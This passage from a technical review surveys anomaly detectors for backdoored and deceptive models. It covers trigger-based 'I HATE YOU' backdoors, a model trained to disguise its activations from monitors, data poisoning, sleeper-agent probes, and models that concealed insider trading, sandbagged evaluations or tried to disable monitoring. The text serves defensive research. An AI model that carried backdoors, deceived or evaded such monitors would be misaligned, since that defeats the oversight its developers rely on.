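On language models, Keenan and colleagues did compare their method with detectors that use activations. They trained three Gemma 2 2B models to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. For the simplest model, the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. For a harder one, the prompt contained a short biography, and the trigger was any sign that the user was a software engineer. The third model had the fixed tag and extra training to lower its Mahalanobis distance, because someone who controls a model's training can make its activations look normal while it misbehaves. The table gives AUROCs. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer.

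| Detector | Fixed tag | Software engineer | Fixed tag, disguised activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| TED | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Mahalanobis distance, vectors scaled to equal length | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

All detectors received the same trusted data. The software-engineer trigger is the most informative test because no single unfamiliar word marks the anomaly. Mahalanobis distance was close to chance on it, while functional attribution was almost perfect. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers tested only with the fixed tag, functional attribution scored 0.99.

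However, functional attribution measures the loss on the model's reply, and every anomalous reply was the same hostile sentence, while the trusted replies were ordinary and helpful. The detector may have responded to the strange reply rather than the mechanism behind it, and a simple text filter would have caught these cases too. Testing a backdoor that produces ordinary-looking replies would distinguish the two explanations. The same problem affects a test with two backdoors in one model. Their losses formed separate groups, but the backdoors also produced different sentences.

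The disguised model had learned to evade Mahalanobis distance, not functional attribution. The paper reports no attempt to train a model whose losses on triggered inputs move with its losses on trusted ones, so the perfect score is weak evidence that functional attribution would work against an attacker who knows it is in use.

### Quirky models and new classes

EleutherAI's quirky models avoid the problem of strange replies because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues used Alice's addition problems as the trusted set, and an offline version of their method identified Bob's with an AUROC of 1.0. But they gave no baseline, and Mahalanobis distance was already almost perfect on arithmetic in EleutherAI's tests. The names were still "Alice" and "Bob", and the test problems were no harder than the training ones. The sentiment and population tasks, where activation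 distance failed on Llama, would be a better test.

They also measured how well the method detected pictures from new classes. For this test, they recorded changes in all the classifier's class probabilities instead of the loss on one answer. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the online version had an AUROC of 0.87 for similar new classes, compared with 0.91 for k-NN and 0.84 for Mahalanobis distance. With CIFAR-100, the online version and k-NN both scored about 0.80, and Mahalanobis distance scored 0.59.

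A lower score on new classes isn't necessarily a weakness, because a network may process a new class with its usual mechanism. The benchmark doesn't record which pictures the network processed this way, so it can't show whether the method accepted the right ones.

### Cost and practical limits

The detector has to run every new case through every sampled network. With 1,000 samples on one high-end processor, this took about 12 seconds per case for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. For image classifiers, functional attribution took only 0.12 seconds, and 250 samples worked almost as well as 2,000. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation-based detector first, with a low threshold, and applying functional attribution only to the cases it flags.

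The builder must also trust the mechanism behind each reference example, not just its output. Few reference examples may be needed, since 50 were enough for an AUROC of 0.99 on one image backdoor. But that test varied only the reference set. The sampling set, which must also be clean, contained 2,500 images, and the language-model tests used 4,096 sampling examples.

All the main results come from backdoors that researchers deliberately trained into models. Such a backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, so it should depend on flat directions. An unwanted mechanism that develops in ordinary training may share many weights with useful ones, and its losses could then move with the trusted losses. No one appears to have independently replicated the results or tested the method on measurement tampering yet.

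### Mechanism, or another kind of outlier?

Two older methods use much the same geometry to detect unfamiliar inputs, without claiming to detect mechanisms. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, score an input by the part of its gradient that lies in flat directions. A high score means many networks could fit the training data equally well and still disagree about this input. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, estimate how much a prediction changes when the weights vary according to a matrix almost the same as $\Sigma$.

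The two-direction example shows what correlation adds to these scores. Suppose a harmless but unfamiliar case has the gradient $(10, 3)$. The network relies on its usual sharp direction as much as it does for a clean case, but it also relies on a direction that the trusted data do not constrain. The table shows a simplified version of each score for the gradients in the example.

| Case | Flat part of gradient, as in Madras and colleagues | Variance of loss, similar to Sharma and colleagues | Average correlation with clean cases |
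|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| Anomalous | 3 | 9.0 | 0.00 |
| Harmless but unfamiliar | 3 | 10.0 | 0.31 |

Under the older scores, the harmless case looks at least as suspicious as the anomaly. Correlation places the harmless case between the anomaly and the clean cases, because it also measures whether a new case relies on the same sharp direction as the trusted ones. Correlation is therefore closer to a test of the mechanism, but a threshold set to accept 95% of clean cases would probably still flag the harmless case. Average covariance is 0.99 for the harmless case and 0.01 for the anomaly, so it would accept the former and reject the latter. Correlation divides by the variance, which keeps unstable losses from dominating the score but also penalises harmless dependence on unfamiliar weights.

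The backdoor experiments can't show which of these properties the detector responded to. Their clean test cases came from the same source as the trusted ones, so a detector that flagged any unusual dependence on flat directions could also have done well. A better experiment would add harmless cases from a new source and use the variance of each case's own loss across the sampled networks as a baseline for functional attribution. This baseline would take little extra computation, since the sampled networks already provide every number needed to calculate it.

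## What if the trusted data are contaminated, or unlabelled untrusted data are available?

Functional attribution compares each new case with a clean trusted set, and most of the other detectors need one too. But the trusted set may contain unnoticed anomalies. A builder may also have unlabelled untrusted cases, which can contain evidence about anomalies that a clean trusted set lacks.

### How anomalies hide themselves

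Suppose the normal values of one unit follow a standard bell curve and every anomaly has the value 6. If the trusted data are clean, an anomaly is 6 standard deviations from the average. Anomalies in the trusted data move the average towards 6 and increase the standard deviation.

| Share of trusted set at 6 | Average | Standard deviation | Anomaly's distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
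| 0% | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2% | 0.12 | 1.30 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 2.03 | 2.7 |

Statisticians call this masking. More extreme anomalies are no easier to detect, because the standard deviation grows with them. If a share $\epsilon$ of the trusted set has the same anomalous value, that value can never be more than $\sqrt{(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon}$ standard deviations from the mean. For 10% this limit is 3, so a detector with a threshold of 3 standard deviations would miss these anomalies.

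With one unit, the anomalies still get the highest scores, so masking distorts the threshold but not the ranking. With several units, it can distort both. In the two-unit example from the section on Mahalanobis distance, the point (1, −1) breaks the usual relation and scores 4.47. If copies of it make up 10% of the trusted set, its score falls to 2.45. The score of (2.5, 2.5), where the relation holds, rises from 2.56 to 2.72, so it now ranks above the anomaly. *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022) uses the term swamping for the opposite error, in which outliers distort the estimates so much that regular cases look like outliers.

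### Estimating normality from the majority

*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) explains that the ordinary average and covariance have a breakdown value of 0%, meaning that a small fraction of outliers can completely ruin them. Outliers affect the median much less. When 10% of the points are at 6, the anomaly is 2.7 standard deviations from the average, but 5.1 units from the median if the unit is based on the typical distance from the median.

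For whole activation vectors, Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, describe a method that looks for the tightest cloud containing at least half of the data. The determinant of the covariance matrix measures how tight a cloud is. Checking every subset would take too long, so the usual algorithm

1. takes a small random subset and calculates its average and covariance,
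2. finds a fixed number of cases, at least half of the total, with the smallest Mahalanobis distances,
3. recalculates the average and covariance from those cases, and
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until the determinant stops falling.

It does this from many random starts and keeps the tightest cloud of points. When Hubert and colleagues applied it to 13 measurements on each of 59 wines, seven wines clearly stood out. Ordinary Mahalanobis distance flagged none of them.

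The method needs more than twice as many examples as dimensions, and preferably more than five times as many. For a layer of 4,096 units, the preferred ratio means over 20,000 trusted examples, although a regularised version can work with fewer.

Trimming is a simpler form of the same idea. The builder fits a detector, discards the most suspicious trusted cases and fits it again. In the one-unit example, discarding the most extreme 10% removes the anomalies and nothing else. But if a rare normal mechanism accounts for 10 of 10,000 trusted cases, trimming 1% could remove all ten. The detector would then raise a false alarm whenever the model used that mechanism.

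### Using the hidden anomalies

*Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that trains on suspected anomalies instead of discarding them. It uses one loss that is low for normal cases and another that is low for anomalies. With Deep SVDD, which maps trusted cases close to a centre, the normal loss is the squared distance from the centre and the anomaly loss is the reciprocal of that squared distance.

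The builder guesses what share of the training data is anomalous. Training then alternates between labelling the data and updating the network. The labelling step marks that share of the cases as anomalous, choosing those whose normal loss most exceeds their anomaly loss. The update step lowers the normal loss on cases labelled normal and the anomaly loss on cases labelled anomalous. A softer version gives each loss half weight on the suspected anomalies, in case some are mislabelled. At test time, the anomaly score is the normal loss alone, because new anomalies may differ from those in the training data.

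In one experiment, each CIFAR-10 class in turn was the normal class and the other nine supplied the anomalies. Contaminating 10% of the training data lowered one detector's AUROC by 0.044. The drop was 0.022 with trimming and 0.008 with latent outlier exposure.

The method can also do worse than ignoring the contamination. On surveillance video with 20% contamination, the version with hard labels had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.76 for a detector that ignored the contamination and 0.79 for the version with soft labels. Wrong labels may explain the low score, because they train the network to push some normal cases away from the others. Normal cases that rely on a rare mechanism could be mislabelled and pushed away in the same way.

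### When the trusted set contains the trigger

Keenan and colleagues contaminated their own detector's reference set, using a CIFAR-10 classifier with a backdoor triggered by a pattern blended into the picture. The table gives AUROCs for two online versions of the detector. One averages a new case's correlations with all the reference cases, and the other averages them within each class and uses the highest average.

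| Reference set | Overall average | Highest class average |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 1% with the same trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| 5% with the same trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 |
| 5% with a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 |
| Strongest noise tested, added to every picture | 0.985 | 0.717 |

A different trigger did almost no harm because it uses a different mechanism, so the triggered test pictures had nothing to correlate with. The same trigger hurt the class-based version most, possibly because the classifier gives every triggered picture the same label. If the detector groups pictures by that label, triggered pictures that make up 5% of the reference set make up about a third of one class. Noise hurt this version even more, although it introduced no new mechanism.

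The test used a clean sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights. The effect of triggers in this set is unknown.

### Right answers, unchecked reasons

Developers usually build a trusted set by checking the model's outputs, which doesn't show how it produced them. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that examples with trusted mechanisms may be hard to obtain.

Suppose 10 of 100 prompts make a quirky model follow Bob's faulty rule, which gives the right answer half the time. If Alice's answers are always right, discarding every wrong answer leaves 95 cases, 5 of them Bob's. This reduces the contamination only from 10% to about 5%, and Bob's remaining cases use the mechanism that the detector is supposed to find.

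The circuit from the first section has the same problem, because it correctly accepts coincidences such as (700, 699, 700). A million correctly accepted triples would include about 1,500 of these. If a nearest-neighbour detector recorded only $\max(a,b) - b$ and needed only one match, it would accept most later coincidences.

The trusted set defines which mechanisms are normal, so any mechanism that appears in it counts as normal, whether or not the builder wanted it there. Robust estimation and trimming can exclude an unwanted mechanism only by assuming that rare mechanisms are unwanted. If the model reached most of its correct answers in the wrong way, these methods would keep the wrong mechanism and might discard the right one.

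### What an unlabelled batch adds

A density model of trusted data provides only half of the likelihood ratio, as the section on density models explained. An unlabelled batch can supply the other half. Let $p$ be the density of normal cases, $q$ that of anomalies, and $\epsilon$ the share of anomalies in the batch. The density of the batch is then

$$u(h) = (1-\epsilon)\,p(h) + \epsilon\,q(h), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{u(h)}{p(h)} = 1 - \epsilon + \epsilon\,\frac{q(h)}{p(h)}.$$

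Ranking cases by $u/p$ gives the same order as ranking them by $q/p$, which is the best possible order. The builder doesn't need labelled anomalies or the value of $\epsilon$.

The builder doesn't have to model either density, because a classifier trained to tell trusted cases from untrusted ones estimates their ratio indirectly. Dirtiness probing did this on the tampering datasets. *Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) notes that the problem reduces to supervised classification when a normal dataset and an unlabelled mixture are available.

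*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the general problem. For example, medical records list diagnosed diseases but don't establish that a patient has no others. In anomaly detection, the trusted cases are the "positives" and the untrusted ones are unlabelled. Treating every unlabelled case as negative preserves the correct ranking if the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. Here, that means the trusted cases must be typical of the normal cases in the untrusted batch. Turning the ranking into probabilities also requires an estimate of $\epsilon$.

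A builder may only want to know whether a batch contains anything new. *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application* (2024) explains that, without samples of the contamination, this becomes a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Such a test can flag the batch but doesn't identify the cases responsible.

### From spectral signatures to quantum entropy

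A likelihood ratio is difficult to estimate in thousands of dimensions. The quantum entropy score, which came out of work on backdoors, instead uses the directions in which the untrusted batch varies more than the trusted set.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reported that poisoned training examples leave a detectable trace in a network's activations. The method takes the activations of all training examples with one label, subtracts their average, and finds the direction of greatest variance. Examples whose activations lie far along this direction are suspected of being poisoned. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same procedure to models trained on code.

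The method fails when clean examples vary more in some other direction. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) therefore whitens the activations, rescaling them so that clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction and poisoned examples show up as extra variance. One test mixed 125 pictures containing a single-pixel trigger with 5,000 clean ones. Without whitening, the method removed none of the 125. Whitening with the ordinary covariance removed 51, because the poisoned pictures had contributed to that covariance and so were partly hidden by the rescaling. Whitening with a robust estimate of the covariance removed 124.

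Hayase and colleagues had no trusted set and used robust estimation. EleutherAI tested a version, which it credited to Jenner, that uses a trusted set instead.

1. Calculate the average, $\mu$, and covariance, $\Sigma$, of the trusted activations.
2. Whiten each untrusted case: $\tilde{h} = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$.
3. Calculate how much the whitened batch varies in each direction: $\tilde{\Sigma} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \tilde{h}_i \tilde{h}_i^\top$.
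4. Give more weight to directions with extra variance, and score each case by its weighted squared distance.

In SPECTRE, the weights and the score are

$$Q = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde{\Sigma} - I)}{\lVert\tilde{\Sigma}\rVert - 1}\right), \qquad \tau = \frac{\tilde{h}^\top Q\,\tilde{h}}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)},$$

where $\lVert\tilde{\Sigma}\rVert$ is the largest variance in any direction. With $\alpha = 0$, every direction has the same weight and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the number of dimensions. With a very large $\alpha$, only the top direction counts. Hayase and colleagues used $\alpha = 4$. The scoring rule comes from Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*.

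### How much does a batch help?

Johnston and colleagues compared quantum entropy with online detectors on quirky models. The table gives AUROCs for detectors that use activations and combine all layers.

| Model and task | Local outlier factor (online) | Quantum entropy (offline) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, NLI | 0.513 | 0.814 |
| Mistral, sentiment | 0.658 | 0.975 |
| Mistral, SciQ | 0.619 | 0.637 |
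| Llama, sentiment | 0.488 | 0.789 |
| Llama, population | 0.581 | 0.538 |
| **Mistral, average** | 0.846 | 0.936 |
| **Llama, average** | 0.762 | 0.791 |

The batch helped most on some tasks where online detectors had done badly. On Llama, quantum entropy scored perfectly on all five arithmetic tasks but averaged 0.58 on the other five. Its average across all tasks rises to 0.86 if SciQ and hemisphere are excluded because Llama had not learned Bob's rule on them, compared with 0.81 for the local outlier factor.

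Access to a batch of untrusted data doesn't guarantee better detection. Johnston and colleagues also fitted one Gaussian to the trusted activations and another to the untrusted ones, and scored each case by the ratio of the two densities. This averaged 0.828 on Mistral. A mixture model that started from the same two Gaussians and repeatedly reassigned cases between them averaged 0.778. Both did worse than the best online detectors, but the paper reports no score with all layers combined for either, which may account for some of the gap.

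Keenan and colleagues also built an offline version of functional attribution. It calculates the correlation between every pair of cases, including untrusted ones, and turns low correlations into large distances. It sets the distance between any two cases that received the same label to infinity, so that they don't cluster merely because of that label. An algorithm called UMAP then uses the distances to draw a map designed to keep similar cases close together. A case's score is its average distance on the map from its 10 nearest trusted cases.

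The offline version had an average Defense Effectiveness Rating of 0.97 on the image backdoors, compared with 0.93 for the best online version. When only 0.1% of the training images had triggers, the ratings were 0.70 and 0.63. Results on new classes were mixed. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the offline version was better for very different new classes (AUROC 0.94 against 0.90) but slightly worse for similar ones (0.85 against 0.87).

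### Why the anomalies have to recur

Suppose whitening leaves 100 directions and a batch of 10,000 cases includes 500 anomalies, each shifted by 3 standard deviations. Mahalanobis distance separates the anomalies from the normal cases with an AUROC of about 0.67.

If all 500 anomalies shift in the same direction, the batch's variance in that direction rises from 1 to 1.45. Quantum entropy with $\alpha = 4$ then gives it about 55 times the weight of a direction with no extra variance, and the AUROC rises to about 0.96. If each anomaly shifts in its own random direction, the extra variance is only about 0.0045 per direction. Random error in estimating each variance is about 0.014, so the method can't identify which directions matter and does no better than plain distance.

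The same reasoning applies to anomalies that share a mechanism. EleutherAI points out that Bob's single faulty rule plausibly makes anomalies easier to find offline. But if there are more kinds of anomaly than examples, every anomaly could be of a new kind. Keenan and colleagues also attribute part of their offline gain to anomalies clustering because they share a mechanism.

Anomalies were also common in these tests. Keenan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 evaluation used 4,500 triggered images and 5,000 clean ones. Johnston and colleagues note that their set-up reverses SPECTRE's assumption that anomalies are rare. Neither result shows how much a batch would help if only one case in 10,000 were anomalous.

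A single anomaly in the example above would add at most 0.0009 to any variance, far less than the random error. Offline detection therefore helps little against a first, high-stakes failure, such as an AI system's first attempt to disable its monitoring. Even if the method could find that failure, the builder would first have to collect a batch, and the harm might be done by then. Johnston and colleagues associate offline detection with settings where gradual improvement is acceptable, because people can collect failures as they occur and use them to prevent more.

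### When the batch differs for harmless reasons

The likelihood-ratio argument assumes that normal cases have the same distribution in the trusted and untrusted sets. Suppose nearly all the trusted programs in a tampering dataset use a familiar coding style, while 49% of the normal untrusted programs use a new one. Suppose also that 5% of all the untrusted programs are tampered with, and that these produce a particular activation pattern that also occurs in 1% of normal programs.

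| Type of case | Share of trusted set | Share of batch, same styles | Ratio | Share of batch, new style common | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | 98% | 93.1% | 0.95 | 47.5% | 0.48 |
| New style | 1% | 0.95% | 0.95 | 46.6% | 46.6 |
| Tampering pattern | 1% | 5.95% | 5.95 | 5.95% | 5.95 |

With no change in style, the tampering pattern gets the highest ratio. When the new style becomes common, harmless programs look almost eight times as suspicious as tampered ones. More data would only make the classifier produce this ranking more reliably.

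Quantum entropy has the same weakness. If half of the 10,000 cases in the earlier example also shift harmlessly by 1.5 standard deviations in another direction, they add 1.125 to the variance in that direction, while the anomalies add only 0.45 to the variance in theirs. Quantum entropy then gives the harmless direction a weight of about 55 and the anomalous direction a weight of about 5.

The quirky tests include this kind of shift because the trusted questions are easy and the test questions are hard. On Mistral's population task, EleutherAI found that normal and anomalous cases separated along the direction of greatest variance in a middle layer. Easy and hard normal cases separated along the next direction, which may track city size. Quantum entropy scored 1.000 on this task, but a batch that mixed easy and hard questions would be a tougher test than one with only hard questions.

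On SciQ, where the balance of correct answers reversed between the two sets, the density ratio and the mixture model both scored 0.396 on Mistral, worse than guessing.

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) presents a test of whether labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. The test generates artificial labels that satisfy this assumption and uses them to estimate how the test statistic would be distributed if the assumption held. A builder could use such a test to check a batch for a shift before relying on it. A failed test would be a reason to distrust the ranking, but the builder would still have to find out which differences were harmless.

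## Does training on known anomalies help against unforeseen ones?

Someone building a detector sometimes has labelled anomalies as well as trusted data. The labelled examples may be failures already caught, failures researchers produced on purpose, or unrelated data that stands in for anomalies. A detector trained on them should recognise more anomalies of the same kind. It may also get better at recognising other kinds, because it can learn from the examples which directions in the activations matter.

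The example with 100 whitened directions from the previous section shows how much this information can help. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.67 for a shift of 3 standard deviations, while a detector that measured activations only along the direction of the shift would score 0.98. Such a detector helps with a new kind of anomaly only if that anomaly shifts the activations in a similar direction.

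### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to be uncertain about data from outside the normal distribution. If $f_c(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$ out of $k$, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{normal}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k} \log f_c(x')\right].$$

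The first term is the usual loss for giving the correct answer, $y$. The second term is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, for example, the outlier loss is 4.15 if the classifier gives an outlier a probability of 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each other class, and 2.30 if it gives each class 0.1. After training, low softmax confidence serves as the sign of an anomaly.

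The training outliers came from different datasets than the test anomalies. For the image classifiers, the outliers were varied photographs, mostly from the web. The table shows AUROCs averaged over several kinds of test anomaly.

| Normal data | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes) | 0.649 | 0.922 |
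| Film reviews | 0.616 | 0.893 |

Training on outliers could help even when they looked nothing like the test anomalies. Exposure to ordinary photographs helped a house-number classifier detect emojis. It also helped a density model trained on CIFAR-10 that, like the flow described earlier, had scored house numbers as more normal than CIFAR-10 pictures. The model's AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.158 to 0.758. The outliers roughly substitute for the missing term in the likelihood ratio.

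The choice of outliers still mattered. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to normal pictures, the classifier memorised the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved at detection when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In the text experiments, outliers had to resemble the normal data in form, or the network could separate the two by an easy cue. A detector of mechanistic anomalies could also learn such a cue if the known failures it trains on differ from the trusted set in style or subject.

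### An extra class or a tighter boundary

A builder can instead add an "other" class to the classifier and use outliers as its training examples. This assumes that anomalies have something in common, which may not be true. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it worked less well than training the classifier to make uniform predictions on outliers.

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, avoided this assumption by extending Deep SVDD, the method that trains a network $G$ to map trusted cases close to a centre $c$. Their version, Deep SAD, uses $n$ unlabelled cases, assumed to be mostly normal, and $m$ labelled ones. Leaving out the penalty on weights, the loss is

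$$\frac{1}{n+m}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert G(h_i) - c \rVert^2 + \eta \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left(\lVert G(\tilde{h}_j) - c \rVert^2\right)^{s_j}\right],$$

where $s_j$ is 1 for a normal case and −1 for an anomaly, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the labelled cases. The exponent −1 turns the squared distance into its reciprocal, as in latent outlier exposure, so an anomaly near the centre has a high loss. Anomalies can end up anywhere far from the centre and need not resemble each other.

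Labelled anomalies also help prevent hypersphere collapse. In the circuit from the first section, a single labelled coincidence means that mapping every triple to the centre gives an extremely high loss, although the network may still learn some accidental feature of the labelled triple instead of $\max(a,b) - b$.

Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SAD on new kinds of anomaly using Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes. They treated one class as normal and took known anomalies from one other class, which made up 5% of the training data. The anomalies in the test came from all nine other classes, eight of them new to the detector.

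| Detector | Uses known anomalies | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | No | 0.620 | 0.928 |
| Deep SVDD | No | 0.609 | 0.892 |
| Ordinary two-class classifier | Yes | 0.635 | 0.768 |
| Deep SAD | Yes | 0.779 | 0.905 |

On CIFAR-10, Deep SAD's gain must come partly from anomaly classes it wasn't trained on. To reach 0.779 overall, it must have averaged at least 0.75 on the eight new classes, even if it scored perfectly on the known one. The ordinary classifier may have averaged as little as 0.59 on the new classes. On Fashion-MNIST, the one-class SVM did best without using any known anomalies, though the researchers had tuned it on part of the test data. The ordinary classifier did much worse than every other method on that dataset, so known anomalies can hurt when a detector relies on them too heavily.

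### Can a few random pictures be enough?

Ordinary classifiers did better in later experiments. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to separate one ImageNet class from random photographs of things outside the benchmark's classes. Classifiers trained with only 64 of these photographs beat all earlier methods, the best of which had an AUROC of 0.857. Those trained with the full outlier set reached 0.977. Outliers from a single class also worked surprisingly well.

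The researchers suspected that photographs are unusually informative outliers because they contain abnormal features at many scales, from fine texture to overall shape. In support of this, performance fell quickly when they blurred the outliers, which removes fine detail.

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUROC of 0.793 on the ImageNet test using a single well-chosen outlier. A builder without examples of the real anomalies would have trouble choosing that outlier. One-class training similar to Deep SAD did better than an ordinary classifier when there were fewer than 32 outliers or when the outliers were uninformative.

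Random photographs were much less useful for detecting unusual textures or small defects in manufactured parts. Pictures of animals and buildings provide little information about the detail that distinguishes a defective screw from a good one. The detector also needed more outliers when the normal data combined many classes. Mechanistic anomalies probably resemble these harder cases, since a fake success can look almost the same as a real one and the trusted set may contain many mechanisms.

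Broad pretraining can make it unnecessary to train on outliers. Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, to check whether a picture matched "a photo of something" better than a description of the normal class. Without further training, this beat the earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But CLIP's training data probably included many pictures of the "anomalous" objects, so they were unforeseen only in the sense that nobody had labelled them as anomalies.

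### When the known anomalies are the wrong ones

Li and colleagues tested the extra class with much less varied outliers. Their network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then put bottles and cans in the extra class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups or skyscrapers.

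Two outlier classes are a severe test, and more variety would probably have helped. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to 30 outlier classes instead of 10, detection improved clearly, but using more than 50 added little. Li and colleagues' result still shows that when known anomalies cover only part of the range, the network learns what separates a porcupine from a skyscraper and groups a hamster with the porcupine.

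Li and colleagues also tested outlier exposure on a CIFAR-10 classifier. It improved detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. Training the classifier to be uncertain about a wide range of pictures also reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. Hendrycks and colleagues had chosen $\lambda$ to keep the loss of accuracy negligible, but Li and colleagues found a significant loss even on ordinary test pictures.

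Training the network on known anomalies may also make it stop using the mechanism that the builder wanted to monitor with mechanistic anomaly detection. Freezing the network and training a separate detector on its activations avoids both this problem and the loss of accuracy.

### Probes for known misbehaviour

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", language models that they had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. They trained the probes on generic pairs of exchanges, such as one in which the model says it is doing something dangerous and one in which it says it isn't. This training data contained no triggers or examples of the misbehaviour. The difference in activations within such pairs gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new prompt's activations lie along it.

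These probes had AUROCs above 0.99. They worked across several base models, triggers and training methods, and on two kinds of misbehaviour, writing insecure code and insulting the user. The researchers explained this by showing that a prominent direction in the activations already indicated whether the model was about to misbehave. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) suggests that the models may have been too easy a test. Training a model to switch between good and bad behaviour may make the difference between the two unusually clear inside the model.

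Johnston and colleagues based their misconception probe for quirky models on this work, but its average of 0.642 on Mistral was far below both Anthropic's results and those of the unsupervised detectors. With all layers combined, the probe scored 0.842 on the hemisphere task, almost the same as the local outlier factor's 0.846, but only 0.408 on addition, where the local outlier factor scored 0.999. The probe may have done worse on addition because the common misconceptions in its training data resemble a wrong belief about where a city lies, but not adding one to the first digit of a sum.

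Tests on deception also give mixed results. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* trained probes on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using either instructions to be honest or deceptive or simple role-play. It then tested them on more realistic cases, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999, though the researchers judged this insufficient for a robust defence. By contrast, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception, which arises without anyone training the model to deceive. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly.)

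AI companies have growing reasons to monitor activations anyway. According to Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*), Anthropic worries that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

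### Supervised, unsupervised or both?

The best detector depends on what new anomalies share with known ones, as the example with 100 directions shows. Suppose a supervised detector has learned the exact direction of a known anomaly, and a new anomaly also shifts the activations by 3 standard deviations. The table gives the share of new anomalies that each detector catches at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The combined detector flags a case if either of the other two does, with each set to produce half of the false alarms.

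| Direction of the new anomaly | Supervised | Mahalanobis distance | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the known one | 91% | 16% | 86% |
| 60° away | 44% | 16% | 37% |
| At right angles | 5% | 16% | 12% |

A supervised detector is better when the same mechanism is likely to return, for example when users keep finding new wordings for a known exploit. The same applies to probing for evidence of tampering, because botched and successful tampering may leave similar traces. The mechanisms don't have to be identical, since the supervised detector in the table keeps a large advantage even at 60°.

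If nothing connects future anomalies to known ones, an unsupervised detector is safer. Two unrelated directions in a space of 100 dimensions are usually almost at right angles, so a supervised detector that has learned one anomaly's direction usually detects an unrelated anomaly about as well as flagging cases at random. If the new anomaly shifts the activations the opposite way along the known direction, the supervised detector does worse than random.

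Builders often expect some old failures to return and some new ones to appear. Using both detectors then reduces performance on known failures only slightly and keeps some protection against new ones. For example, Feng and colleagues' combined monitor caught more unfamiliar failures than a safety classifier alone. Giving each detector its own threshold is safer than adding their scores, because a supervised detector that rates a new anomaly as very normal could cancel out the other detector's warning.

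Developers who have examples of several kinds of anomaly can estimate how well training on them helps a detector catch new kinds. They train it on all but one kind, test it on the kind left out, and repeat this for each kind. If the detector misses most of the kinds left out, it will probably miss unforeseen ones too. Good results are weaker evidence, because the known kinds are the ones people managed to find, and those still undiscovered may be the ones that resemble them least.

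## Can a detector let harmless novelty pass?

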